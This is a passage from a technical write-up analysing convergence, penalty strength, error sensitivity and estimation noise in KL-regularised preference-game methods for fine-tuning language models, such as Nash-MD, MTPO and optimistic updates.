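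where the sign depends on which direction counts as positive. The length of this number is $\sqrt{(1-\eta\tau)^2 + \eta^2/12}$, and the deviation shrinks only if that is below 1, which requires

$$\eta < \frac{2\tau}{\tau^2 + 1/12}.$$

The limit is about 2.14 at $\tau = 0.1$ and about 0.24 at $\tau = 0.01$. At $\tau = 0$ no step size works. For small $\tau$ the limit is close to $24\tau$, so a penalty ten times weaker allows steps only about a tenth as large. A few cases:

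| penalty $\tau$ | step size $\eta$ | factor per step | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.041 | spirals outward |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.945 | converges |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.114 | spirals outward |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.031 | spirals outward |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.9994 | converges very slowly |

The second and last rows use nearly the best step size for their penalties. At $\tau = 0.1$ the error halves in about 12 steps, but at $\tau = 0.01$ it takes about 1,150. A weak penalty slows convergence both because it allows only small steps and because it pulls less strongly in each.

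These figures describe behaviour near the equilibrium. A theorem by Sokota and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues use, covers the whole path for a closely related update that evaluates the penalty at the new policy instead of the current one. It guarantees convergence if $\eta \le \tau/L^2$, where $L$ measures how fast the payoff gradients can change. In rock-paper-scissors, $L$ can be set to $1/2$, so at $\tau = 0.1$ convergence is guaranteed for step sizes up to 0.4. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) also reports that regularisation alone gives last-iterate convergence if the step size is on the order of $\tau$.

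### Jumping straight to the best reply

If $\eta = 1/\tau$, the current logits drop out of the update, and each step jumps to the penalised best reply. The old policy then affects the new one only as the opponent to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, each jump multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium by $\pm 0.289i/\tau$, so policies that start near the equilibrium converge to it only if $\tau$ exceeds about 0.289. At $\tau = 0.1$, where smaller steps work well, each jump nearly triples the deviation.

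Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, give a condition that guarantees convergence from the reference policy. It uses the table $(P - 1/2)/\tau$ minus the closest table in which each entry is the sum of a number for one response and a number for the other. If the largest entry of the difference is below 1, the best-reply steps converge, and each step multiplies the distance to equilibrium by at most that entry. In rock-paper-scissors, the subtraction doesn't reduce the largest entry, which is $1/(2\tau)$, so the theorem requires $\tau > 0.5$. For $\tau$ between 0.289 and 0.5, the theorem doesn't apply, but the steps still converge if they start close enough to the equilibrium.

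The condition shows that cycles can threaten convergence, while strong preferences alone do not. Suppose three responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 0, 1 and 2. The strongest preference is 88% to 12%, but subtracting differences between scores removes almost all of the table, and any $\tau$ above about 0.027 satisfies the condition. With two responses, the subtraction removes everything, and a single jump reaches the equilibrium because the best reply does not depend on the opponent. The preferences of the three raters in the background section form a cycle, but each majority is only two to one, so both rock-paper-scissors thresholds fall to a third of their values, about 0.096 near the equilibrium and 0.167 for the theorem.

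Koriyama and Liang believe that fast last-iterate convergence for general preferences requires a term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. This is consistent with the calculation for their kind of update, since below 0.289 the jumps diverge but smaller steps do not. This does not imply that convergence requires a penalty toward the reference.

### Reaching the original equilibrium without a penalty

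Anticipating how the opponent will move can also stop the spiral. *Optimistic multiplicative weights* uses the most recent win rates as a forecast. In the version that Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, implemented, each round has two updates:

$$\theta_{t+1/2} = \theta_t + \eta P\pi_{t-1/2}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta P\pi_{t+1/2}.$$

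The first update starts from $\theta_t$ and uses the win rates against the previous trial policy to produce a new one. The second also starts from $\theta_t$ but uses the win rates against the new trial policy.

Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, the ordinary update moves the policy at a right angle to its deviation from equilibrium. The forecast adds a correction for the latest change in the policy, which is turned another 90 degrees and so points back toward the equilibrium. With $\eta = 1$ and no penalty, each round multiplies the deviation by about 0.953, so it shrinks nearly as fast as with a penalty of $\tau = 0.1$. Near this equilibrium, the rule converges for any $\eta$ below 2.

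Chen and colleagues prove that the policy converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game, meaning that after a burn-in period the error bound shrinks by a constant factor per step. The proof requires that some equilibrium has full support and that $\eta$ times the largest departure of any win probability from 1/2 is below 1/2. Wei and colleagues had earlier proved linear convergence for games with a unique equilibrium.

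Full support is a demanding assumption because every response must win exactly half the time against the equilibrium. If there are only two responses, they must tie exactly. In a larger set, a single gibberish response that loses to everything violates the assumption. The theorem for unique equilibria still applies when some responses are gibberish, but not when the equilibrium includes two interchangeable paraphrases, because these create many equilibria. A language model can write both gibberish and paraphrases, so neither theorem covers the full set of its responses.

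The burn-in can also be very long in theory. One factor in the bound is the square of the number of responses divided by the sixth power of the smallest equilibrium probability. If the equilibrium gives each of 1,000 responses the same probability, that factor is $10^{24}$. Chen and colleagues think their bounds are loose. But *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) cites a proof that the last iterate of this method can converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case, so no bound on the speed can hold for every game. This is compatible with linear convergence because the linear rate depends on the game.

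In experiments with 10 responses and a separate logit for each, the optimistic method converged linearly on every preference table that Chen and colleagues tried. It also did best with a neural network and 100 responses. The penalised algorithms, run with a penalty strength of 0.001, levelled off at a duality gap that depended on the penalty. Most of the tables were built to have full-support equilibria, so the tests mostly covered cases where the theorem's assumption holds. The team lacked the computing resources to try the method on a large language model.

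Optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO) has gone through that test, but accounts of its theory conflict because they describe different versions of the paper. Chen and colleagues' comparison table lists ONPO as converging only on average. They cite the February 2025 preprint, which proves only that the average policy's duality gap falls in proportion to $1/T$. The NeurIPS 2025 version, whose abstract claims linear convergence of the last iterate, adds a theorem for the last policy. The theorem builds on Wei and colleagues' analysis and assumes a unique equilibrium and $\eta \le 1/8$.

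Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and compared ONPO with INPO, a related method that penalises both players. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline, ONPO's length-adjusted win rates were 42.8% and 48.6%, against 35.3% and 44.2% for INPO. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, ONPO won with the first model and lost narrowly with the second. These results make it hard to argue that good fine-tuning needs a penalty toward the reference. They are weak evidence about convergence, because a win rate against one baseline does not measure exploitability and the reported step sizes, from about 67 to 200, are more than 500 times the theorem's limit.

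The KL term in each step limits how far the policy moves in that step, but not how far it moves in total. Over $T$ rounds of plain self-play, the log-odds between two responses can change by as much as $\eta T$, and nothing pulls them back. Zhang and colleagues argue that an explicit penalty is unnecessary because the per-step term already keeps the policy close to where it started. However, a developer who wants the penalty for safety, or because the preference model is unreliable far from the reference, cannot rely on that term alone.

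Research on small games offers other routes to convergence. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) shows that BNN dynamics, another way of updating probabilities, approaches the original equilibrium without regularisation. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves last-iterate convergence on every zero-sum matrix game, even those with many equilibria, so the result would still hold when the possible responses include gibberish and paraphrases. But regret matching keeps a running total for every possible action, and a language model has far too many possible responses for that.

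The penalty toward the reference is sufficient for last-iterate convergence if the steps are small enough, but it is not necessary. Its main advantage is convenience, because the guarantee needs no assumptions about cycles, ties or bad responses, and many developers already want the penalty for other reasons. A developer who wants the original equilibrium can use an optimistic update and accept weaker guarantees, or keep the penalty and move the reference during training.

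## Setting the strength of the penalty

A larger penalty strength $\tau$ speeds up convergence, as the previous section showed, and makes the equilibrium less sensitive to mistakes in the preference model. However, it can also make the final policy lose more often to rivals that are not penalized.

### How far a rival can beat the penalised equilibrium

Let $\pi^*$ be the penalised equilibrium. No rival $\pi'$ can get more than 1/2 against it in the penalised game:

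$$P(\pi' \succ \pi^*) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi', \mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \mu) \le \frac12.$$

Moving the penalties to the right gives a bound on the rival's advantage in the original game:

$$P(\pi' \succ \pi^*) - \frac12 \le \tau\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi', \mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \mu)\right].$$

A rival can therefore beat $\pi^*$ only by moving further from the reference than $\pi^*$ has, and each extra unit of divergence gains it at most $\tau$. A rival that always gives one response $y'$ has a divergence of $\log 1/\mu(y')$, so

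$$P(y' \succ \pi^*) - \frac12 \le \tau\left(\log\frac{1}{\mu(y')} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \mu)\right).$$

In the original game, some single response is always a best reply, so the largest value of the right side bounds the exploitability of $\pi^*$.

The guarantee weakens for responses that the reference rarely gives. If a response wins 80% of comparisons with $\pi^*$, an advantage of 0.3 over an even split, its reference probability is at most $e^{-0.3/\tau}$. This bound is about 0.05 at $\tau = 0.1$ and about $10^{-13}$ at $\tau = 0.01$. A response can be this rare without having such an advantage.

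In the earlier example with two responses, nine people in ten prefer response 1, and the reference gives it 1% of the time. The best rival always gives response 1:

| $\tau$ | equilibrium probability of response 1 | exploitability | bound | bound without the KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.372 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.258 | 0.361 | 0.461 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.230 |
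| 0.02 | above 0.999999 | below $10^{-7}$ | below $10^{-7}$ | 0.092 |

The change is abrupt. Response 1 starts 4.6 behind in log-odds, and the preference adds $0.4/\tau$ to its log-odds, so Response 1 becomes the more likely response once $\tau$ falls below about 0.087. A developer who tried only $\tau = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.1$ would see exploitability fall slowly and might not expect it to almost vanish at $\tau = 0.05$.

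The KL term matters most when the equilibrium is far from the reference. Published bounds often omit it because its value is unknown until the game is solved. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied players who incur a KL penalty for departing from a policy that imitates humans. For two-player zero-sum games, they prove that their algorithm's average policies approach a pair from which neither player can gain more than $\tau \log(1/\mu_{\min})$ by deviating in the original game, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the minimum reference mass, the smallest non-zero probability in $\mu$. (If the players have different penalties or references, the larger of the two values applies.) In rock-paper-scissors with the rock-heavy reference and $\tau = 0.1$, the bound is 0.139, while the actual exploitability is 0.033.

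Zhou and colleagues turn a bound of this kind into a rule for choosing $\tau$. To reach a duality gap of at most $\delta$ in the original game with $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible responses, they set

$$\tau = \frac{\delta}{4 \log |\mathcal{Y}|}.$$

The penalty can then account for at most half of $\delta$, which leaves the other half for the error that remains when training stops. With 1,000 responses and $\delta = 0.1$, $\tau$ is about 0.0036. A smaller $\delta$ needs a weaker penalty, which slows training, so the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to $1/\delta$. The rule requires exact win rates and a uniform reference, so the reference cannot be a useful language model.

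### Long responses and ordinary opponents

Bounds based on the rarest response are almost useless for long texts. If the reference gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 1/2, then $\log 1/\mu(y) \approx 139$ for the whole response, and keeping $\tau \log 1/\mu(y)$ below 0.1 requires $\tau$ below about 0.0007.

But many strings give essentially the same answer, so it is more useful to apply the bound for general rivals to a set $S$ of responses. Let the rival answer as the reference would if it could only give responses in $S$. The rival's divergence is then $\log 1/\mu(S)$, where $\mu(S)$ is the total reference probability of the set. If the reference asks a clarifying question 1% of the time, whatever its wording or length, the rival that always asks one has an advantage of at most $4.6\tau$, or 0.092 at $\tau = 0.02$.

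So the guarantee is meaningful for every kind of answer that the reference gives occasionally, but it offers little protection against kinds that the reference almost never gives. Those rare answers may include the improvements that preference training is meant to find.

Developers sometimes need other qualities more than low exploitability. In Colonel Blotto, a two-player game of dividing coins among battlefields, Jacob and colleagues found that a stronger penalty raised exploitability, as expected from the theory. They also tested a version of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and conquest, without negotiation. Search with a weak penalty of 0.001 toward human play scored about 5% higher on average than search without a penalty, and it predicted human moves better. With a penalty of 0.1, search predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much.

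Exploitability measures how a policy does against its worst possible opponent, but the opponents in these Diplomacy tests were much more ordinary. Diplomacy also rewards players for following the conventions of potential allies, and preference games have no equivalent incentive. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a penalty would improve a language model's win rate, but it shows that the least exploitable policy does not necessarily score best against realistic opponents.

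### How errors in the preference model move the equilibrium

Suppose a preference model $\hat P$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ about every pair of responses, and let $\hat\pi$ be the penalised equilibrium computed from it. The equilibrium formula says that $\tau \log \pi^*(y)/\mu(y)$ equals the win rate of $y$ against $\pi^*$, up to a constant. The same holds for $\hat\pi$ with the win rates from $\hat P$. Subtracting one equation from the other and taking the inner product with $\hat\pi - \pi^*$ gives

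$$\tau\left[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi, \pi^*) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \hat\pi)\right] = \left\langle \hat\pi - \pi^*,\; \hat P\hat\pi - P\pi^* \right\rangle.$$

The difference $\hat P\hat\pi - P\pi^*$ is the sum of $\hat P(\hat\pi - \pi^*)$ and $(\hat P - P)\pi^*$. The first part contributes nothing to the inner product, because the win rates cancel as they did in the convergence argument. No entry of the second part is larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, so the right side is at most $\varepsilon$ times the total absolute difference $\|\hat\pi - \pi^*\|_1$. The left side is at least $\tau$ times the square of that difference. Dividing gives

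$$\|\hat\pi - \pi^*\|_1 \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the equilibrium moves by at most 0.4. The largest possible difference between two policies is 2, so at most 20 percentage points of probability shift from some responses to others. At $\tau = 0.01$ the bound is 2, so it no longer limits how far the equilibrium can move.

The original equilibrium has no such stability. Suppose 49% of people prefer the first of two responses, the preference model estimates 51%, and the reference is uniform. Replacing the true preference with the estimate changes the original equilibrium from always giving the second response to always giving the first, so the absolute changes in the two probabilities sum to 2. With $\tau = 0.05$, the probability of the first response rises only from 0.45 to 0.55, and the changes sum to 0.2.

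However, the flip does little harm, since the second response beats the first in only 51% of comparisons. More generally, an original equilibrium computed from $\hat P$ has a true exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$, because no response beats it more than half the time according to $\hat P$. When the preference model is about equally accurate everywhere, the penalty mainly makes the result reproducible, so that two preference models trained on different samples of the same population lead to similar policies. The argument that a penalty protects against bad responses depends on the model being much less accurate about responses far from the reference.

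Lowering $\tau$ can also tighten one bound while loosening the other. A developer needs $\tau \le 0.022$ to ensure, without relying on the KL term, that no kind of answer with 1% reference probability has an advantage above 0.1. At that strength, a preference error of 0.02 could move the equilibrium by up to 0.92.

Random noise in the updates is another reason to avoid a very weak penalty. Zhou and colleagues bound the duality gap that remains in the penalised game when the win rates used in each step are noisy. With the largest step size their theorem allows, reducing $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes this bound about 65 times as large.

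### How much data a penalised game needs

In the penalised game, the loss from a preference error is quadratic in the error. If the true best reply to $\hat\pi$ is $q$, then the exploitability of $\hat\pi$ in the penalised game is $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi, q)$. The logits of $\hat\pi$ and $q$ differ by at most $\varepsilon/\tau$, apart from a constant, and the divergence between two softmax policies is at most half the square of the largest difference between their logits. The exploitability is therefore at most

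$$\tau \cdot \frac12\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}\right)^2 = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\tau},$$

which is 0.004 for $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\tau = 0.05$. Halving the error divides this bound by four. Since statistical errors typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons, one would hope for a loss that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

No dataset makes a preference model equally accurate everywhere. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) proves a $1/n$ rate without assuming uniform accuracy. The paper studies *offline* learning, in which the developer has only a fixed set of comparisons. Its method fits a preference model by least squares and solves the penalised game that the model defines. The theorem assumes that the model is chosen from a finite class that contains the true preferences, although standard measures of complexity can replace the size of the class.

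The theorem also assumes that the data adequately cover comparisons between the equilibrium policy and every possible rival, because a policy is an equilibrium only if no rival beats it. Comparisons among the equilibrium policy's own responses aren't enough. Zhang and colleagues measure this coverage with a constant $C$, the largest factor by which the model's average squared error can grow between the dataset and comparisons of any rival with the equilibrium policy. Cui and Du showed earlier that offline learning of zero-sum games needs this kind of coverage.

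The constant $C$ can be as large as about a million for only 1,000 responses, if the preference model has a separate entry for every ordered pair and the dataset draws pairs uniformly. $C$ can be much smaller for a neural preference model that generalises from one response to similar ones, but the theorem includes no estimate of $C$ for any real model.

Under these assumptions, the duality gap of the learned policies in the penalised game is at most of order

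$$\left(\frac1\tau + \frac{1}{\tau^3}\right)\frac{C \log(N/\delta)}{n},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate preference models and $\delta$ is now the probability that the guarantee fails. Earlier work by Ye and colleagues had a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ for the same kind of game. With a rate of $1/n$, reducing the gap tenfold takes ten times as much data, whereas with a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ it takes a hundred times as much.

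Ye and colleagues relied on *pessimism*, the standard approach in offline learning. A pessimistic method lowers its estimate of a response's payoff when the data contain little information about that response, so that the policy does not favor a response because its payoff was overestimated by chance. The remaining loss is proportional to the estimation error, which leads to the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. The method needs either a reliable measure of uncertainty for every comparison or a search for the worst preference model that still fits the data, and both complicate training.

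Because the penalised equilibrium is stable, the data don't have to cover whatever policy the method learns. In the sensitivity argument above, the only errors that remained were in $(\hat P - P)\pi^*$, the win rates of responses against the true equilibrium policy. These are exactly the comparisons that the coverage assumption requires, and an overestimate elsewhere cannot pull the learned policy far from $\pi^*$. The term $1/\tau^3$ arises because the simpler bound $\varepsilon^2/(2\tau)$ requires accurate win rates against the learned policy. Replacing these with win rates against $\pi^*$ introduces the distance between the two policies, which grows as $\tau$ shrinks.

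The fast rate applies only to the penalised game. A developer who wants the original equilibrium has to reduce $\tau$ as the dataset grows. The loss due to the penalty is roughly proportional to $\tau$, but the bound on the statistical loss scales as $1/(\tau^3 n)$, so it rises quickly as $\tau$ falls. If $C$ stays the same, the value of $\tau$ that minimises their sum gives a total that falls only as $n^{-1/4}$. These are upper bounds, so the true loss could fall faster, but the theorem doesn't show that a penalty reduces the data needed when the target is the original game.

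Solving the fitted game exactly may take too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues also analyse $T$ steps of self-play that start from the reference. The last policy has the same statistical guarantee plus an optimisation error of order $1/(\tau\sqrt T)$. Their proof bounds this error by $24/(\tau\sqrt{T+1})$, so at $\tau = 0.1$ the bound falls to 0.1 only after nearly six million steps. Since the extragradient method of Zhou and colleagues converges linearly when win rates are exact, the slow rate probably comes from the choice of solver rather than from the data.

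### What the equilibrium provides for people who disagree

Win rates count how many people prefer a response but not how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study what this means for average satisfaction. They suppose that each person assigns every response a utility $u(y)$ between 0 and 1 and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b\,[u(y) - u(y')]\right)}.$$

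This is a separate Bradley-Terry model for each person. People can have completely different utilities, but they share the number $b$, which sets how reliably they choose the response they like more. At $b = 5$, a person who gives one response a utility of 1 and another a utility of 0 picks the first more than 99% of the time.

For any penalty strength, the average utility of the penalised equilibrium is at least a fraction

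$$\frac{2}{b}\cdot\frac{1 - e^{-b}}{1 + e^{-b}}$$

of the highest average utility that any policy can reach without diverging further from the reference. The fraction is about 92% at $b = 1$, 39% at $b = 5$ and 20% at $b = 10$.

The proof is short. As shown above, $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against any policy that is no further from the reference, including the one with the highest average utility. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, one can bound the logistic curve above by a linear function of the two utilities:

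$$P(y \succ y') - \frac12 \le b\left[\frac{U(y)}{4} - \ell\,U(y')\right], \qquad \ell = \frac{1}{2b}\cdot\frac{1 - e^{-b}}{1 + e^{-b}},$$

where $U(y)$ is the average utility of $y$ across the population. Averaging over responses from $\pi^*$ and from the best policy makes the left side at least zero. The average utility of $\pi^*$ must then be at least $4\ell$ times that of the best policy, which is the fraction above.

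If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a larger fraction for every population when there are many responses. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which a small minority strongly favours one response and is indifferent to the rest, while the majority mildly favours every other response. They choose the group sizes so that every pair of responses ties. The minority's favourite has a higher average utility than the rest, but better optimisation cannot reveal this because the comparisons don't record how strongly people feel.

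RLHF can do far worse in another example, which has three responses. Nearly all the comparisons involve the third, which the reference almost never gives. The fitted scores describe contests with the third response well but put the other two in the wrong order. The KL limit keeps the policy from giving the third response often, so RLHF has to choose mainly between the two misordered responses. Its share of the achievable utility can shrink exponentially as $b$ grows. The example relies on comparisons from a very different distribution than the reference, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two distributions are the same.

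All of these results consider one prompt at a time and put everyone's utility on a common scale from 0 to 1. They also assume that everyone shares the same $b$, so they don't cover a population in which some people choose much more carefully than others. A policy can also have high average utility while serving a minority badly.

The guarantee also doesn't help much in choosing $\tau$. The fraction is the same for every penalty strength, but a stronger penalty keeps the equilibrium closer to the reference, so the guarantee compares it with a smaller set of policies. When $\tau$ is very large, the equilibrium is almost identical to the reference, and the guarantee compares it only with policies that are nearly the same.

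## Locating the instability that an unbounded penalty causes

At the penalised equilibrium, every log-ratio lies between $-1/(2\tau)$ and $1/\tau$, so the penalty is bounded there. It also stays bounded during training if training starts at the reference policy and uses exact updates. Instability comes from policies whose log-ratios have drifted outside these limits, from taking the wrong kind of step, from estimating the penalty with samples, and from crediting each player with its opponent's penalty.

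A short calculation shows that the path is safe. Take the simultaneous mirror update and write $u_t(y)$ for the logit of $y$ minus $\log\mu(y)$, which equals the log-ratio up to a constant shared by all responses. The update becomes

$$u_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta\tau)\,u_t(y) + \eta\tau \cdot \frac{P(y \succ \pi_t)}{\tau}.$$

At the reference, $u_0(y) = 0$ for every response. If $\eta\tau \le 1$, each new value is a weighted average of the old value and a number between 0 and $1/\tau$, so every value stays in that range. The shared constant lies in the same range, so no log-ratio exceeds $1/\tau$ in absolute value.

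This holds even when the policy fails to converge. In rock-paper-scissors with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\eta = 3$, the policy spirals away from the equilibrium but its log-ratios stay within 10, so cycling and an exploding penalty are separate problems.

### The scale of the penalty after a policy has drifted

Suppose a policy has drifted from the reference until the log-ratio of a 400-token response averages 0.5 per token. The log-ratio of the whole response is then 200, and at $\tau = 0.05$ the penalty is 10, whereas the preference payoff lies between 0 and 1. At equilibrium with this $\tau$, no response has a log-ratio above 20, so the penalty on a single response is at most 1.

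The drift per token looks modest, since an average of 0.5 means that each token is typically about 65% more likely than under the reference. To stay within the equilibrium limit over 400 tokens, the average would have to be at most 0.05, or about 5% more likely. The judge gives one verdict whatever the response's length, but at the same drift per token the penalty would grow with length, from 1 for a response of 40 tokens to 100 for one of 4,000.

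At this scale, the preferences have little effect on training, which mostly undoes the policy's drift from the reference. Turning a certain loss into a certain win improves the objective only as much as lowering the log-ratio by 20, a tenth of its value. A developer can create a log-ratio this large by starting from a model that has already had preference training while keeping an older model as the reference. It can also arise when updating a neural network on some responses changes its probabilities for others.

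Exact mirror updates recover from such a start, so a large penalty does not by itself cause lasting damage. If the values of $u$ initially span 200, then with $\eta = 1$ each step removes at least 5% of the excess over 20, and at least half of it is gone after 14 steps.

### Curvature and the kind of step

The slope of the penalty with respect to the probability $\pi(y)$ is $\tau\left(\log \pi(y)/\mu(y) + 1\right)$, and the second derivative is $\tau/\pi(y)$. The slope therefore changes more sharply with $\pi(y)$ for rarer responses, and an ordinary gradient step on probabilities does not adjust for this.

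For example, suppose the reference gives a response one time in a million, the current policy gives it half as often, and the judge is indifferent between all responses. The right correction is to double the policy's probability. With $\tau = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.01$, a gradient step instead raises it to about 347 in a million, ignoring the small adjustment that keeps the total at one. The slope then points strongly the other way, and the next step would take the probability below zero, to about $-2{,}600$ in a million. Stability near the reference requires a step size below $2\mu(y)/\tau$, which is 0.00004 here.

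Mirror descent avoids this problem because it updates log-probabilities. If the preferences favor no response over another, each step multiplies the deviation in log-probability by $1-\eta\tau$, regardless of the response's probability. The deviation shrinks as long as $\eta\tau$ is below 2, which at $\tau = 0.05$ means a step size below 40. Cyclic preferences impose a much tighter limit. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference and the same $\tau$, the largest stable step size is about 1.17.

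Language models output logits, but an ordinary gradient step on logits is not a mirror descent step. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the logit of $y$ is

$$\tau\,\pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu)\right].$$

The factor $\pi(y)$ prevents the overshoot, but it also makes the correction of rare responses extremely slow. The differences are large for a response that the reference gives one time in a million, at $\tau = 0.05$ and $\eta = 1$:

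| kind of step | factor on a small deviation | value | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient step on probabilities | $1 - \eta\tau/\pi(y)$ | −49,999 | diverges at once |
| mirror descent step | $1 - \eta\tau$ | 0.95 | halves in 14 steps |
| gradient step on logits | $1 - \eta\tau\,\pi(y)$ | 0.99999995 | halves in 14 million steps |

The last row assumes a separate logit for every response. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so training on common responses also changes the logits of rare ones, which can help or hurt.

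Gradient steps on probabilities are impractical for language models anyway. Zhou and colleagues point out that the result of each step must be projected back onto the set of valid probability distributions, which is intractable for a neural network. The unbounded curvature of the KL divergence is therefore mainly a reason for caution when applying general results on gradient methods, because the step sizes in those results depend on the largest curvature.

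### When one sample dominates the gradient

Neural training does not compute the penalty exactly. It draws responses and uses their log-ratios. In the gradient estimate of Munos and colleagues, a response $y$ compared with an opponent's response $y'$ contributes

$$\nabla \log\pi(y)\left(P(y \succ y') - \frac12 - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right).$$

The preference part, $P(y \succ y') - 1/2$, lies between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. For a response with a log-ratio of 200, the penalty part at $\tau = 0.05$ is $-10$, which is 20 times the preference part's maximum magnitude.

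Such responses do the most harm when they are rare. Suppose the policy gives responses with a log-ratio of 200 one time in a thousand and otherwise matches the reference. Its divergence is about 0.2. A batch of 64 responses has a 94% chance of containing none of these rare responses, and the estimated divergence is then close to zero. If the batch contains one, the estimate jumps to about 3.1. The estimate is right on average, but it takes about 100,000 responses to bring its standard error down to a tenth of the true value. The penalty therefore has almost no effect on most updates and a very large effect on about one in sixteen.

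Responses that the policy gives *less* often than the reference cause little noise, even though their log-ratios can be just as extreme. If the policy is $r$ times as likely as the reference to give $y$, then $y$ contributes $\mu(y)\,r\log^2 r$ to the average squared log-ratio. For $r$ below 1, $r \log^2 r$ is at most $4/e^2 \approx 0.54$, so all such responses together contribute at most 0.54, compared with 40 from the rare responses in the example above.

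Munos and colleagues mention a standard way to reduce the noise: multiply each token's gradient only by the log-ratios of that token and those after it. In a 400-token response with a log-ratio of 0.5 per token, this halves the average multiplier from 200 to about 100, but the first token's multiplier is still 200. Clipping the log-ratio would limit the multiplier but bias the gradient.

The noise is small within the equilibrium limits because the penalty on a sampled response is at most 1. This is another reason to keep a policy from drifting.

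The bound of Zhou and colleagues for noisy win rates does not cover noise from estimating the penalty. Their update computes the penalty directly from the logits of the current and reference policies, whereas neural training often estimates it from a few sampled log-ratios.

### The credit for the opponent's penalty

In the constant-sum form of the game, a player's payoff includes $\tau$ times the log-ratio of the opponent's response. If the log-ratio is 200 for the opponent's response and zero for the player's, then at $\tau = 0.05$ the player receives between 10 and 11 and the opponent between $-10$ and $-9$. A method whose analysis requires payoffs between 0 and 1 cannot use these payoffs as they are.

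The player cannot influence the credit, so the credit adds nothing to the player's average gradient, but it can add noise. If an implementation multiplies $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ by the whole payoff, the credit adds a term of size 10 that cancels only over many samples. Leaving the credit out easily avoids this, as Munos and colleagues do in the formula above. The multi-turn method MTPO and INPO also omit it.

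An implementation that uses one model for both players can also get the gradient wrong. If it differentiates through both copies, the gradient is zero, because the payoff is always 1/2 when both players use the same policy. Munos and colleagues avoid this by treating the opponent as a constant when they differentiate.

### Why one convergence bound depends on the rarest response

Several convergence theorems contain a quantity that grows with the largest possible log-ratio. One way to bound log-ratios is through the minimum reference mass $\mu_{\min}$. A policy gives each response a probability of at most one, so no log-ratio exceeds $\log(1/\mu_{\min})$.

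The theorem for MTPO, the algorithm that Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, uses this limit. For a conversation with one turn, it guarantees that after $t$ steps

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_t) \le \frac{32}{t+1}\max\left\{\frac{1}{\tau^2},\; \log^2\mu_{\min}\right\}.$$

The corresponding bound for Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, is $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ after $T$ steps and does not contain $\mu_{\min}$. MTPO's bound depends on $\mu_{\min}$ only through the square of its logarithm, although Munos and colleagues describe MTPO's speed as depending on the inverse of $\mu_{\min}$. The logarithmic dependence is much milder than an inverse one for a short list of responses, but it is still severe for long texts because the logarithm's magnitude grows with length. If the rarest response has 400 tokens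 and the reference gives each token a probability of 1/2, the logarithm is about $-277$. At $\tau = 0.05$, the MTPO bound then falls to 0.1 after about 25 million steps, compared with 32,000 for Nash-MD.

The two algorithms are almost the same. With a single turn, MTPO is the simultaneous mirror update. Nash-MD first blends the current policy with the reference,

$$\pi_t^\mu(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau},$$

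and then takes a mirror descent step that starts from the blend and plays against the blend. In both, the new log-probability is a weighted average of the current and reference log-probabilities plus $\eta$ times a win rate. They differ only in the opponent, which is the current policy in MTPO and the blend in Nash-MD.

Both proofs use the same inequality for mirror descent. If a step adds a vector $\delta$ to the log-probabilities, the divergence from the equilibrium changes by a term that measures progress plus an error of at most $2\max_y \delta(y)^2$. The proofs differ in what they count as part of $\delta$:

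- In the Nash-MD proof, the step starts from the blend, so $\delta(y)$ is only $\eta P(y \succ \pi_t^\mu)$ and the error is at most $2\eta^2$. A separate inequality accounts for the blending. It shows that mixing in the reference brings the policy closer to equilibrium, apart from terms that combine with the win rates to form the penalised payoff.
- In the MTPO proof, the step starts from the current policy, so $\delta(y)$ also contains $-\eta\tau\log\pi_t(y)/\mu(y)$. The error therefore includes the square of a log-ratio, which Shani and colleagues limit with $\mu_{\min}$.

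In the Nash-MD proof, what remains after adding everything up is

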